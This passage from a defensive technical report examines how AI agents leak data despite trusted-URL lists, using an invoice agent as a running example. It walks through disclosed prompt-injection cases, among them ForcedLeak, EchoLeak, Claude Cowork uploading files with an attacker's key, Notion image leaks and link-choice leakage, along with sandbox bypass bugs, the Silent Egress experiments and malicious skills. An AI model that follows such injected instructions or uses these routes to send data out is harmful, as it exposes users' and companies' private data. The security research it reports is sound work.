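| `harlowpaper.example/contact` | No | The wildcard covers subdomains such as `portal`, but not the main domain. |
| `register.example.lookup.example/company/0214` | No | The site belongs to the owner of `lookup.example`, who has put the register's name in front. |

Software that only checked whether the text `register.example` appeared somewhere in a URL would wrongly accept the last address and let the agent visit a stranger's site.

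The entry for the VAT page is too strict to be useful, because the agent has to include a VAT number in the URL to check it. A network filter that reads only server names could not enforce the entry anyway, because it can only allow or block all of `vat.example`.

Products differ in which addresses an entry covers. In Claude Code, a plain entry allows one exact domain name, and a leading asterisk, or wildcard, allows every subdomain. Anthropic's default list contains both `gcr.io` and `*.gcr.io`, which suggests that the wildcard does not cover the main domain. Copilot Studio includes every page of a listed site and accepts wildcards for subdomains. Salesforce accepts wildcards and lets an entry specify a port, the numbered channel a server uses for connections. OpenAI's guide to Codex does not explain whether an entry covers subdomains. Its preset list includes `githubusercontent.com`, whose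 files are on subdomains, which suggests that entries do cover them, but it also lists `launchpad.net` and `ppa.launchpad.net` separately, which suggests that they do not. A customer should test a few addresses before relying on the list.

Wildcards save work but can cover more than the administrator intends. PromptArmor advises against using them for sites that host other people's content. Anthropic's default list includes all subdomains of `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, where Amazon's and Google's customers can store their own files. An attacker can also be a customer, so one way to get data past a list is to send it to the attacker's storage on an allowed domain.

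### Checking addresses without a fixed list

A fixed list can include the company registers that the invoice agent uses, but not the websites of new suppliers. Some products therefore check where an address came from instead of whether someone has approved its domain.

If a Notion Custom Agent generates an address that was not in the original prompt, it pauses and notifies the user, who can approve the address. This could catch an address that an injected instruction has told the agent to build. It could also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, since a search for suppliers, for example, leads to pages that were not in the prompt. People who see too many requests also tend to approve them without reading them.

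Notion does not specify whether an email that automatically starts an agent, such as the invoice agent, counts as part of the prompt. If it does, the agent would follow a link in a fraudulent invoice without stopping to ask. Otherwise, it would have to stop for every supplier's link and might wait until morning for an answer.

OpenAI considered using fixed lists of trusted sites for ChatGPT and found them inadequate. Many respectable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so software that checks only the first domain may let the agent reach a site that isn't on the list. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the exact address instead.

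OpenAI uses an independent index of the web, built by a program that visits public pages as search engines do. The program has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent can load it. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

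The reasoning is that an address containing a user's secret would be new. If an attacker gets the agent to add a customer's name to an address, the resulting address is unlikely to be in the index, even if the attacker's home page is. OpenAI says an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is "much less likely" to contain private data.

For the invoice agent, this check would probably work well on a register's permanent page for an established company. It would work less well on a new search of the register, because the search term may be part of the address. The check also doesn't judge what a page contains, and OpenAI says it does not guarantee that the content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

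OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this protection, called Safe Url, as a way to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. ChatGPT can then show the user what it would send and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in its Atlas browser and for searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks. OpenAI says safety training makes the model refuse in most of the attacks it knows of, so Safe Url is meant for attacks that the training doesn't stop.

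### Switching off the live web

A company can avoid deciding which addresses to trust by turning off live web access. Notion's web access switch does this for Custom Agents, although Notion has not confirmed that the switch covers the agents' new computer. ChatGPT has a broader setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI introduced it for Enterprise and some other organisational plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts in June.

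In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already cached, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode and Deep Research, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files or fetching images from the web. OpenAI describes these limits as deterministic, meaning that they apply regardless of the model's output, so an injected instruction cannot override them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

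However, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off connected apps in workspaces that an administrator manages. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators not to enable apps they do not trust. Even with a trusted app, it advises against letting ChatGPT write anything an attacker might be able to see. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it gives ChatGPT access to more private data that could leak. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a company that uses both products has to restrict Codex separately.

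Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. Cached pages are also a poor substitute for the supplier search because they may not cover new companies, whether a fake one set up last week to send false invoices or an honest business that opened the same week.

### How the products compare

The table compares what each control covers before anyone changes its settings, along with its main documented gap.

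| Product | What it controls | Default | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | Addresses in answers | Redacts unlisted addresses | Actions through tools |
| Copilot Studio | Actions on websites and in desktop apps | Allows all of them | Opening and reading unlisted pages |
| ServiceNow web agents | Sites the agent opens and works on | Allows every site | Harmful content on a listed site |
| Codex cloud | Network traffic | No access after setup | Setup scripts have full access |
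| Claude Code cloud | The environment's network traffic | Allows a list of development sites | GitHub and MCP connections use other routes |
| Notion Custom Agents | Addresses that were not in the prompt | Pauses for approval | No stated rule for links in a triggering email |
| ChatGPT, public-address check | Addresses that load automatically | Loads those in the public index | Harmful text on public pages |
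| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Live web access and related features | Off until someone enables it | Connected apps in managed workspaces |

Notion's entry covers only the pause. Its help pages do not describe a trusted-URL list for the agents' computer or any limits on its network traffic. They also do not make clear whether the pause applies when an agent uses the computer's browser or runs a script on the computer itself.

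The finance team can safely test some of this by turning off web access for a copy of the agent, asking it to open a page on the company's own website, and checking the server's log for the visit. If the visit appears, the setting does not block the browser. They should then ask the agent to request the same page from a script, because a setting that blocks the browser may not block other programs.

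## How does data still get out past a trusted-URL list?

A trusted-URL list can work as intended and still let private data out. Researchers have shown this in products from Salesforce, Anthropic and Microsoft, usually by hiding an instruction in content the agent was already going to read. In other cases, including two in Notion, the data left by a route that no list covered or before a check took effect.

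### A channel outside the list

When Notion released its first agent in September 2025, the agent's web search tool accepted complete web addresses as well as search terms, which left an unguarded way for data to get out. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the security company CodeIntegrity hid instructions in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user asked for a summary, the agent collected client names and revenue figures from the workspace, added them to the address of a server that CodeIntegrity controlled, and passed that address to the search tool.

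Willison (2025) suggested that Notion stop its search tool from accepting web addresses. Search terms would still leave Notion, but they would go to a search provider instead of the attacker. Notion responded on 22 September by improving its detection of hidden instructions, requiring users to approve suspicious or model-generated links, and giving administrators more control over web access. Its statement did not mention any change to what the search tool accepts.

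The network list in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, does not apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or MCP connections, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. A separate rule limits the fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared.

An earlier version of that rule also let the tool in Anthropic's Claude chat follow links on pages it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and persuaded Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. The site had supplied every address, so none looked like something the model had made up. Each choice among the 26 links conveyed log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The case matters for any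 product that checks where an address came from, because an agent can reveal private information by choosing among addresses that contain none.

### A trusted domain that changed hands

Salesforce already had a trusted-URL list when Noma Security found the flaw it named ForcedLeak. Many companies use a Salesforce form on their websites to collect enquiries from possible customers, or leads. Noma submitted an enquiry containing instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent gathered the email addresses of other leads and put them in the URL of an image.

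The browser should have refused to load the image, because Salesforce's pages had a content security policy, which lists the sources a page may load content from. But the policy still included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered this domain, which Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, called "a trusted exfiltration channel", and the lead data appeared in their server's logs.

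The entry was presumably safe when Salesforce added it, but a domain name identifies whoever has it registered now, and a list can't record who that was at the time of approval. Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the policy and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on agents' answers. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the fixes were in place by 8 September 2025, 17 days before the public disclosure. It also includes advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which makes sense because an instruction submitted before the fix would still be in the database.

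The fix gives customers their own list to maintain. As TechNadu noted, a missing domain can disrupt an agent's work, so administrators have a good reason to add entries, but nothing breaks if they forget to remove one. If Harlow Paper closes and lets its domain lapse, the finance team's wildcard entry for `harlowpaper.example` will still allow the domain under its next owner, along with every subdomain that owner creates.

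### A trusted service where outsiders have accounts

When Claude Cowork launched in January 2026, its environment could contact only certain domains. One was the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork could not run without it. Other customers use the same API, which can also store files.

Two days after Cowork launched, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated how an attacker could steal a user's files despite the network filter. A user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a file that looked like a skill. Hidden text in the file contained the access key for an attacker's Anthropic account and instructions to upload a document with it. The agent sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers without asking for approval. The network filter allowed the upload because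 it went to Anthropic.

Johann Rehberger had already reported this route in Claude's chat product. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how he read a short list of approved domains that seemed quite limited and stopped at the first entry, Anthropic's own domain. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but had not fixed the flaw when it released Cowork. After PromptArmor's disclosure, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

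Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the fix, a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to the API only if it carries the session's own token. An attacker's key therefore no longer works. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. Anthropic concluded that each entry on a trusted-URL list is a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent every function the domain offers. Anthropic has since moved Cowork's sessions to its own servers, and its safety page does not describe an equivalent check for them.

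The email application Superhuman also trusted a shared service. It let its pages load images from `docs.google.com`, which hosts Google Forms. Willison reports that a form there will save data included in the URL of an ordinary page request. A hidden instruction in one email could therefore send the contents of dozens of others, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Salesforce uses the same domain as the example in its instructions for adding a trusted URL to Agentforce Coworker. An administrator can prevent the automatic leak by leaving image loading off for that entry, but an employee who clicks a link in an answer could still send data to a form.

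Makers' default lists can include services that let anyone receive data or post material. The browser tool in Google's coding application Antigravity came with a list that included `webhook.site`, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. In November 2025, Google listed data leaks through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix. The preset list that OpenAI offers for Codex includes GitHub, GitLab and SourceForge, which all host material from the public.

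### A trusted service that passes requests on

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that data can reach an attacker even when every request goes to the software maker's own domain. Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the flaw worked.

An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions written as ordinary business text, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector. Later, when the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put private information into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software for removing outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. The content security policy would still have blocked an image loaded directly from the attacker's server, but it allowed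 a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through that service, which sent the private information on to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click anything, and saw at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral add that the patches reportedly let customers keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. Excluding those emails makes Copilot less useful, since many questions about work depend on what a customer or supplier wrote.

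Messaging apps can relay data in a similar way. When an agent posts a link in a chat, the app's server may open it immediately to generate a preview. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor found this problem with Copilot Studio agents in Teams and with certain bots in Slack. The invoice agent reports problems in Slack, so the finance team should check whether Slack previews the links it posts. Notion's "read and reply" permission limits where the agent can post but doesn't restrict the links in its messages.

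A relay also changes where the traffic appears. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the request came from the service's side, so a customer could find no trace of it in the user's browser or on the company's devices. A company whose agent runs on a vendor's machine has the same blind spot, because the agent's traffic never passes through the company's office firewall.

### A request sent before the user answers

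Some products ask a person to approve addresses that are not on the trusted list. This fails if the software contacts the address before asking.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* demonstrated a data leak from a hiring tracker. A user uploaded a CV containing hidden instructions and asked Notion's AI to update the notes on the candidate. The AI added an image to the page whose URL contained the tracker's text. Notion showed a warning and asked whether the user trusted the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, and the user's browser had requested the image. That request sent salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals to the attacker's server, whichever answer the user gave.

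PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. Five days later it was told the finding was "Not Applicable", apparently before anyone at Notion had seen it. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, and Notion had a fix in production that night. The confirmed fix covers edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that Notion Mail's drafting assistant loaded outside images, and its timeline records no fix for that.

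PromptArmor recommended that Notion add a strict content security policy and ensure that its own image servers could not forward requests to other sites. Otherwise, Notion would risk repeating EchoLeak. In the demonstration, a user was present to see the warning, but the invoice agent writes to a shared database with nobody watching, and colleagues open the page afterwards. The team could add a harmless image from its own website to a test row and check whether opening the page produces a request.

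Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which works across a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages, had a gap in its approval rule. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks before sending an email or a Teams message, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it did not ask when the recipient was its own user. These messages could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message. PromptArmor used the image addresses to carry download links that worked for anyone who had them. The attack succeeded in all five trials.

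PromptArmor considers this a risk of the product's design rather than a single bug, and reports no fix. It suggests that administrators limit what users can access and block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads is restrictive because users can then open those files only in a browser, not in the Word or Excel apps.

### Software that misreads the list

The filter itself can also be faulty. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such bugs in Claude Code's sandbox.

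The first concerned customers who wanted no network access. The software treated a setting meant to block all traffic as permission to contact any site. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available.

In the second case, the filter compared the end of the server's full name with the list and approved it, but the operating system stopped reading partway through the name and connected to a different server. The general remedy is to interpret the name once, reject anything malformed, and connect only to the name that passed the check. Anthropic says it released the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before the researcher Aonan Guan reported the bug.

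Guan objected to how quietly Anthropic handled both bugs. The public identifier for the first named a software library that most Claude Code users have never heard of, and the second received no identifier. Teams that had relied on the block-everything setting therefore had no notice that their sandbox had been open. Anthropic's own review of its products found that the widely used isolation components had held up, but the proxy it had written to enforce the list had failed. An administrator can catch the cruder of these faults by asking the agent to open an unlisted site after every settings change.

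### The Silent Egress experiments

These disclosures show that leaks are possible, but not how often an agent would attempt one or how much a trusted-URL list would help. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured both in a laboratory set-up at eBay.

Researchers built an assistant that could make web requests and automatically read any web page a user mentioned. It ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. They put a secret, such as an access key, directly into the model's input, then asked the assistant to summarise a page that contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled.

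They placed the instruction in the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the text of a link. The assistant reached the page either directly or through redirects. The instruction was to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, each in a separate request. They tested each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The server received at least one request in 423 of them (88%). In 95% of these successful attacks, the summary the user saw was harmless, so neither a person reading it nor software that checks only the answer, such as Salesforce's redaction, would have detected the attack.

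The 88% figure counts every run in which a request reached the server, whether or not it contained the secret. When the instruction asked for the whole secret, the server received a request in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 97% of runs. When the instruction asked for the secret in pieces, those figures fell to 185 of 240 and 26%. Lan and colleagues also report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests in only 16% of the runs that used pieces. By their definition, this figure cannot be lower than the 26% for the first request alone, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

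The assistant never contacted the server in 120 further runs with harmless pages. This rules out random requests, but the harmless pages gave the assistant no reason to contact it.

The researchers then tested defences against the version of the attack that puts the instruction in the main text, uses a direct visit and sends the whole secret. The table converts their percentages into runs out of 30.

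| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 20 | 20 |
| Both the marking and the instruction | 17 | 17 |
| Domain list | 30 | 0 |
| Blocking suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
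| All defences together | 0 | 0 |

The domain list produced the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and the software blocked it every time. This was partly inevitable, because the list had four entries with strict matching and the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain far outside it. But the test also shows that the list worked without relying on the model following it, whereas the written instructions did rely on that and failed in more than half of the runs.

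The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter outside the model should change how many requests get through, not how many the model attempts, yet attempts fell to seven with one filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model reworded the secret or avoided random-looking values while the filters were on, but they do not explain how it could have known about the filters. Also, a reworded secret that got past the keyword filter should have reached the server, and none did.

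The 88% also doesn't predict how often an office agent would leak data. The secret was already in the input, and the model had almost no safety instructions and was far smaller than the models office software uses. Lan and colleagues argue that better models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, but the study tested only one model.

They doubt that lists would work as well in practice because a real attacker would not choose a domain that is obviously outside the list. They mention hacked legitimate sites, hijacked subdomains, and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Their defence test covered none of these, but ForcedLeak and EchoLeak had already demonstrated methods similar to two of them in products that companies were using.

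### A trusted destination is not a trusted recipient

A trusted-URL list checks where a request goes, but not what it contains or who can read it on arrival. Data sent to listed destinations has reached unauthorized recipients in three ways: the domain had changed owners, as with ForcedLeak; the service passed the data to another customer, as Anthropic's API did; or the service passed it to another server, as Teams did.

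*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the general condition for a leak as untrusted content controlling something that can both retrieve confidential data and send it out without restriction. EchoLeak suggests that this is slightly too narrow, because Copilot's outgoing requests were restricted and data could still leave through one permitted service.

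The most direct remedy is to narrow the list. Before adding a site, an administrator can ask whether outsiders can open accounts on it, whether it forwards requests, and whether someone will notice if it changes owner. By these tests, `register.example` and `vat.example` are reasonable entries if each belongs to a public body and only that body can read the searches. A general file-sharing site is not a reasonable entry, even if the finance team uses it every day.

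Limiting the agent to read-only requests would have stopped the Claude Cowork leak as PromptArmor demonstrated it. It would not have stopped ForcedLeak, EchoLeak or the leak from the hiring tracker, where the data travelled in the address of an image. It also would not have protected Superhuman's users, because a Google Form can save data from a request meant only to fetch a page.

When a company has to allow a shared service, it can restrict which account the agent uses there. Anthropic's fix for Cowork does this by accepting only the session's own token. This works only if a proxy can read the request and the service requires the sender to identify itself. A public form doesn't require signing in, so there is no account to check. Separate accounts can also reduce the loss. Willison recommends giving coding agents only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, and Anthropic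 keeps users' passwords outside Cowork's environment.

Software can also inspect what a request contains. The filter for random-looking values in Silent Egress used Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the characters in a piece of text are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. The filter blocked values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4.0, on the reasoning that access keys usually score between 4.5 and 5.5. But text of 16 characters or fewer cannot score above 4.0, since log₂ 16 is 4. The 20-character key that Lan and colleagues use as an example scores only about 3.85, so their filter would let it through. Ordinary business information is even harder to recognise, because supplier names and prices look like any other words and numbers. Lan and colleagues recommend comparing several requests to catch data sent out in pieces.

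Leaks by the invoice agent would be especially hard to catch by inspection. Its job is to send suppliers' names and VAT numbers to outside sites, so leaking the supplier list one name at a time would look much like a high volume of normal work. Visits to a new supplier's website can also leak data, because whoever runs the site can read every request it receives. If the separate search agent makes those visits, the site's owner can learn only what the invoice agent included in its question to the search agent. The team can limit that to a name and an address by having software fill in a fixed form instead of letting the invoice agent write the question.

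## What changes when users supply their own scripts and environments?

The software that fills in a form for the search agent would be the finance team's own code, like the script that adds up invoice totals, and Notion has reviewed neither. Such code can make an agent safer by leaving the model less to decide. But it can also contain its own passwords and open its own network connections, which the agent's permissions may not cover.

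### Who wrote the code, and when does it run?

Unreviewed code can enter an agent's environment in several ways.

| Code | Usual author | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setup script | An administrator or user | Before the agent starts |
| Downloaded package | Strangers | During installation, and whenever other code uses it |
| Notion Worker | The customer's developer, often with a coding agent | When an agent calls it, on a schedule, or when another service sends a message |
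| Skill with scripts | A colleague or a stranger | When the agent follows the skill |
| The agent's own code | The model | During the task |

A setup script runs before the agent has read anything, so a hidden instruction in an invoice cannot change it. But the agent writes its own code after reading the invoice, so the company should treat that code as if the invoice's sender might have written it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that such code can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment has.

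A Worker's code is fixed, but the agent chooses the inputs. If a Worker looks up suppliers by registration number, an injected instruction can make the agent look up the wrong number. The instruction can't make the Worker delete a supplier's record, because the Worker has no code for that.

A skill gives the model more freedom. It is a folder containing a document called SKILL.md and any scripts or data its author includes. The model reads the document as instructions and runs the scripts with access to the files, network and passwords already available in its session. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill adds no new privileges but lets the skill's author direct the agent's existing ones.

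### Why page permissions do not limit a script with its own key

Notion gives each Worker a ready-made way to read and write Notion data with the same permissions as the agent that called it, so a Worker that uses only this route can't open a page that the agent can't. For other services, the developer stores a key that the Worker's code reads when it runs.

Suppose the finance team extends its totals script into a Worker that also compares each invoice with the accounting system. The developer gives the Worker a key that can read every ledger and change payment details. The invoice agent still has no access to the bank-details column in Notion, but the Worker can fetch the same details from the accounting system and return them to the agent. The request doesn't touch a Notion page, so Notion's permissions don't apply, and the accounting system checks only that the key is valid.

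The team therefore has to set the limit in the accounting system, by creating a key that can only read invoice totals. If the system offers only broad keys, the Worker's code has to enforce the limit. It can accept an invoice number and return "matches" or "does not match", so the agent never receives the ledger. This is still much safer than signing the agent's browser in to the accounting system, provided that the Worker's code is sound and nobody steals the key.

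Local testing could expose Notion data in a similar way. The ready-made access isn't available on a developer's laptop, so Notion recommends testing with the developer's personal access token, saved in a settings file. A separate command uploads new entries from that file to the hosted Worker. Notion mentions no exception for the token, so a developer who runs the command may leave a token in the Worker that gives access to everything the developer can open.

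### From creation to deletion

Notion has published a fair amount about the environment in which Workers run, but apparently nothing comparable about the computer it gives to agents, including whether that computer uses the same system. In Conffab's *Shipping Sandboxed Workers for Notion Agents*, a recording of a 2026 talk, Notion engineer Adam Hudson describes how Workers run on machines from Vercel, a cloud hosting company.

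| Stage of a Worker's life | What happens | Network | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Notion stores the code and its settings | Upload from the developer's machine | Encrypted in storage |
| Build | A sandbox installs packages, and Notion saves a snapshot of the result | Access to a package registry | Not documented |
| Run | A new virtual machine starts and runs the code | Full access | Readable by the code |
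| End | The machine discards everything not explicitly saved | None | Kept in storage for the next run |

Ordinary containers separate programs but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose everything on the machine. Notion instead creates a new microVM for each run of a Worker. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, files and network connection. Creating one for every run is practical because each starts in under a second and costs a fraction of a cent.

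This keeps a Worker away from other customers' data. According to Vercel, it also keeps the Worker out of the Custom Agent's own environment, which holds that agent's secrets. The sandbox does not protect what the finance team deliberately puts inside it. Anthropic similarly says that isolating the temporary containers where its Claude chat service runs code protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers apart. No code runs on the user's machine.

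Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, in which the customer runs the agent's tools on its own infrastructure or with a provider it chooses, while Anthropic still runs the loop that directs the agent. The customer gains its own network rules and logs, so it can monitor traffic that would otherwise leave from a vendor's machine, but it also has to get those rules right. For a browser or desktop that a developer supplies, OpenAI recommends starting with an almost empty environment that has no personal files or credentials from the host. Its browser example passes an empty list of environment variables, the named settings that a new program usually inherits, because these often include keys.

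Setup often has the widest network access, as it does in Codex, because installing packages requires a connection. Vercel's sandbox can change its network rules while it is running, so a platform can allow downloads first and close the connection before untrusted code starts. But a package can run code as soon as it is installed, while the connection is still open. Teams should therefore keep live keys out of the environment until setup has finished.

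Hudson says Notion gives Workers full network access because customers need to connect them to systems that Notion can't predict. Vercel says its customers can pass network controls on to their own users, but Notion's developer guides describe no such setting. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes the opposite default, in which an agent has no network access until the customer lists the sites it needs.

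Notion limits each Worker to one processor, two gigabytes of memory and five minutes. Hudson says the time limit is imprecise because stopping a job in a distributed system can fail, though the vast majority of jobs finish within ten minutes. The time limit does more to prevent runaway costs than data theft, since a script could send out a supplier list in about four seconds, the time within which half of all tool calls finish.

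Discarding the disk after each invoice prevents leftover files from affecting the next one. But the build snapshot remains, so a malicious package installed in March will run every time until someone rebuilds the Worker. If the package was safe in March and the package's owner adds malicious code in April, the Worker keeps using the safe version until the next rebuild.

Other environments last longer. Google Cloud keeps files from one turn of a conversation to the next, which is convenient for a report that takes several attempts. But if the agent saves a web page that contains an injected instruction, it can encounter that instruction again when it reads the file later. Fleet, an agent product from LangChain, by default cleans up a stopped computer after 14 days if it belongs to one conversation. It never automatically deletes a computer that several conversations share, so an administrator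 has to remove it.

### Using a key without seeing it

Software can let an agent use a key without putting it in the model's input or the sandbox. Anthropic does this in Claude Tag, a beta product that people call from a chat channel. Anthropic's *Connect Notion* explains how to set it up for a Notion workspace.

An administrator creates a Notion integration, which comes with a secret key, and gives it access only to particular pages or databases. The administrator then enters the key in Anthropic's settings and lists `api.notion.com` as the allowed website. When Claude needs a page, the sandbox sends a request without the key. The Agent Proxy, a program outside the sandbox, adds the key and forwards the request to Notion.

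The list of allowed websites protects the key as well as the data. Without it, an injected instruction could make the agent send a request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would attach the key. Anthropic's hosted agent service uses the same method, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by Notte, a company that supplies browsers for agents. The sandbox contains only a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real key only to requests for domains the customer has allowed.

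This arrangement stops an attacker from stealing the key. If a hidden instruction makes the agent print every password it can find, the Notion key won't be among them, so the attacker can't use it later from another computer. But while the agent is running, the attacker can still make it read every page shared with the integration, and change those pages if the integration has permission to edit. The agent can also send out anything it reads through any other open route.

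The key also belongs to the agent rather than to a person, so everyone who can call Claude from a channel the connection covers can use the same access. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Here, the administrator's choice of which pages to share matters more than the proxy.

OpenAI similarly advises developers who run its agents to keep the keys to outside services in a credential broker, a program like Anthropic's proxy. It warns that storing a key in a secure vault doesn't help if the software later copies it into the environment, where the agent's code can read it. The environment still needs one key to connect to OpenAI, but OpenAI limits that key to this use, so an attacker who steals it gains much less.

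The documentation is inconsistent about whether a Worker's code can read secrets. Vercel says Notion required that the code never have access to them, and explains how its proxy can add them to requests. But in Notion's developer guide, the code reads its secrets from environment variables. Vercel may be describing what its sandbox can do rather than what Notion uses it for. Developers follow Notion's guide, so they should assume that every package in a Worker can read every key stored for that Worker and, if the Worker has full network access, send it anywhere.

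Notion stores secrets separately for each Worker. The script that adds up totals needs no key, so the finance team can run it in its own Worker with no secrets. A malicious number-formatting package in that Worker could still steal the invoices the script processes, but not the key to the accounting system.

### Who checks a tool's labels?

Developers can mark a tool as read-only when they add it to a Worker. Under Notion's default policy, an agent can run a read-only tool without asking for permission. Notion treats unmarked tools as able to make changes, so the agent asks first unless someone has changed its settings. Notion applies the same default to tools from MCP servers.

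The person who writes the tool therefore also decides whether it needs approval. Notion's guide doesn't describe any check that the code matches the label. The software does check some other claims. For example, if a developer specifies an output format, the Worker rejects output that doesn't match it. But a tool can make changes and still return correctly formatted output.

A tool's read-only label can become wrong by accident. Someone might change the lookup tool so that it records each search in the accounting system, and forget to remove the label. Even an accurate read-only label doesn't rule out data leaks. Looking up a supplier on an outside service changes nothing there, but it sends the service the supplier's name.

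According to Pandey and colleagues, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the agent may run without asking. Despite the field's name, at least one major agent leaves all other tools available. Of 6,061 skills whose settings they could read, only 770 (about one in eight) declared any tools. In 59% of those, the list understated what the skill's files could do. The field also can't be used to declare access to passwords.

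Studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the reverse, with developers asking for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Developers request extra permissions because a phone blocks an app from using any it didn't request. Skill authors have little reason to list every permission, since a skill can use the ones they leave out.

Customers can have their own code check what a tool is about to do instead of relying on its label. Google's hosted agents support hooks, which are customer scripts that run inside the sandbox before or after each tool call. A script that runs beforehand can refuse the call and tell the model why. But Google's *হুক*, the Bengali edition of its guide to hooks, explains that the call goes ahead if the script crashes, takes too long or returns an unreadable answer. Google chose this so that a broken script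 never stops an application. That makes sense for a logging script, but a security check should block the call if the script breaks.

The rule that decides when a hook runs can also miss tools it should cover. In Google's example, a pattern matches every tool whose name ends in `_file`. This includes the tool that writes a file but not `replace_file_content`, which can change one. Teams should test their hooks with actions the hooks ought to block, and with a deliberately broken script.

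### Flawed and malicious skills

People share skills through public marketplaces, which have grown quickly. Pandey and colleagues cite counts showing that one marketplace grew from 15,082 skills in December 2025 to 73,193 a month later. Several studies in 2026 tried to measure how many skills are dangerous, but their results differ widely because they counted different things.

| Source | Skills examined | Result |
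|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) | 31,132 | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, and about 5% showed signs of malicious intent |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | 98,380 collected, 4,287 run in a sandbox | 157 confirmed as malicious |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | About 5% judged a threat, and about 70% able to do something consequential |

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone else could exploit, so the 26.1% are mostly flawed skills rather than hostile ones. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability as those without. The sample excluded 7,353 skills whose source was no longer available. Marketplaces and users probably remove malicious skills more often than harmless ones, so the real rates may have been higher.

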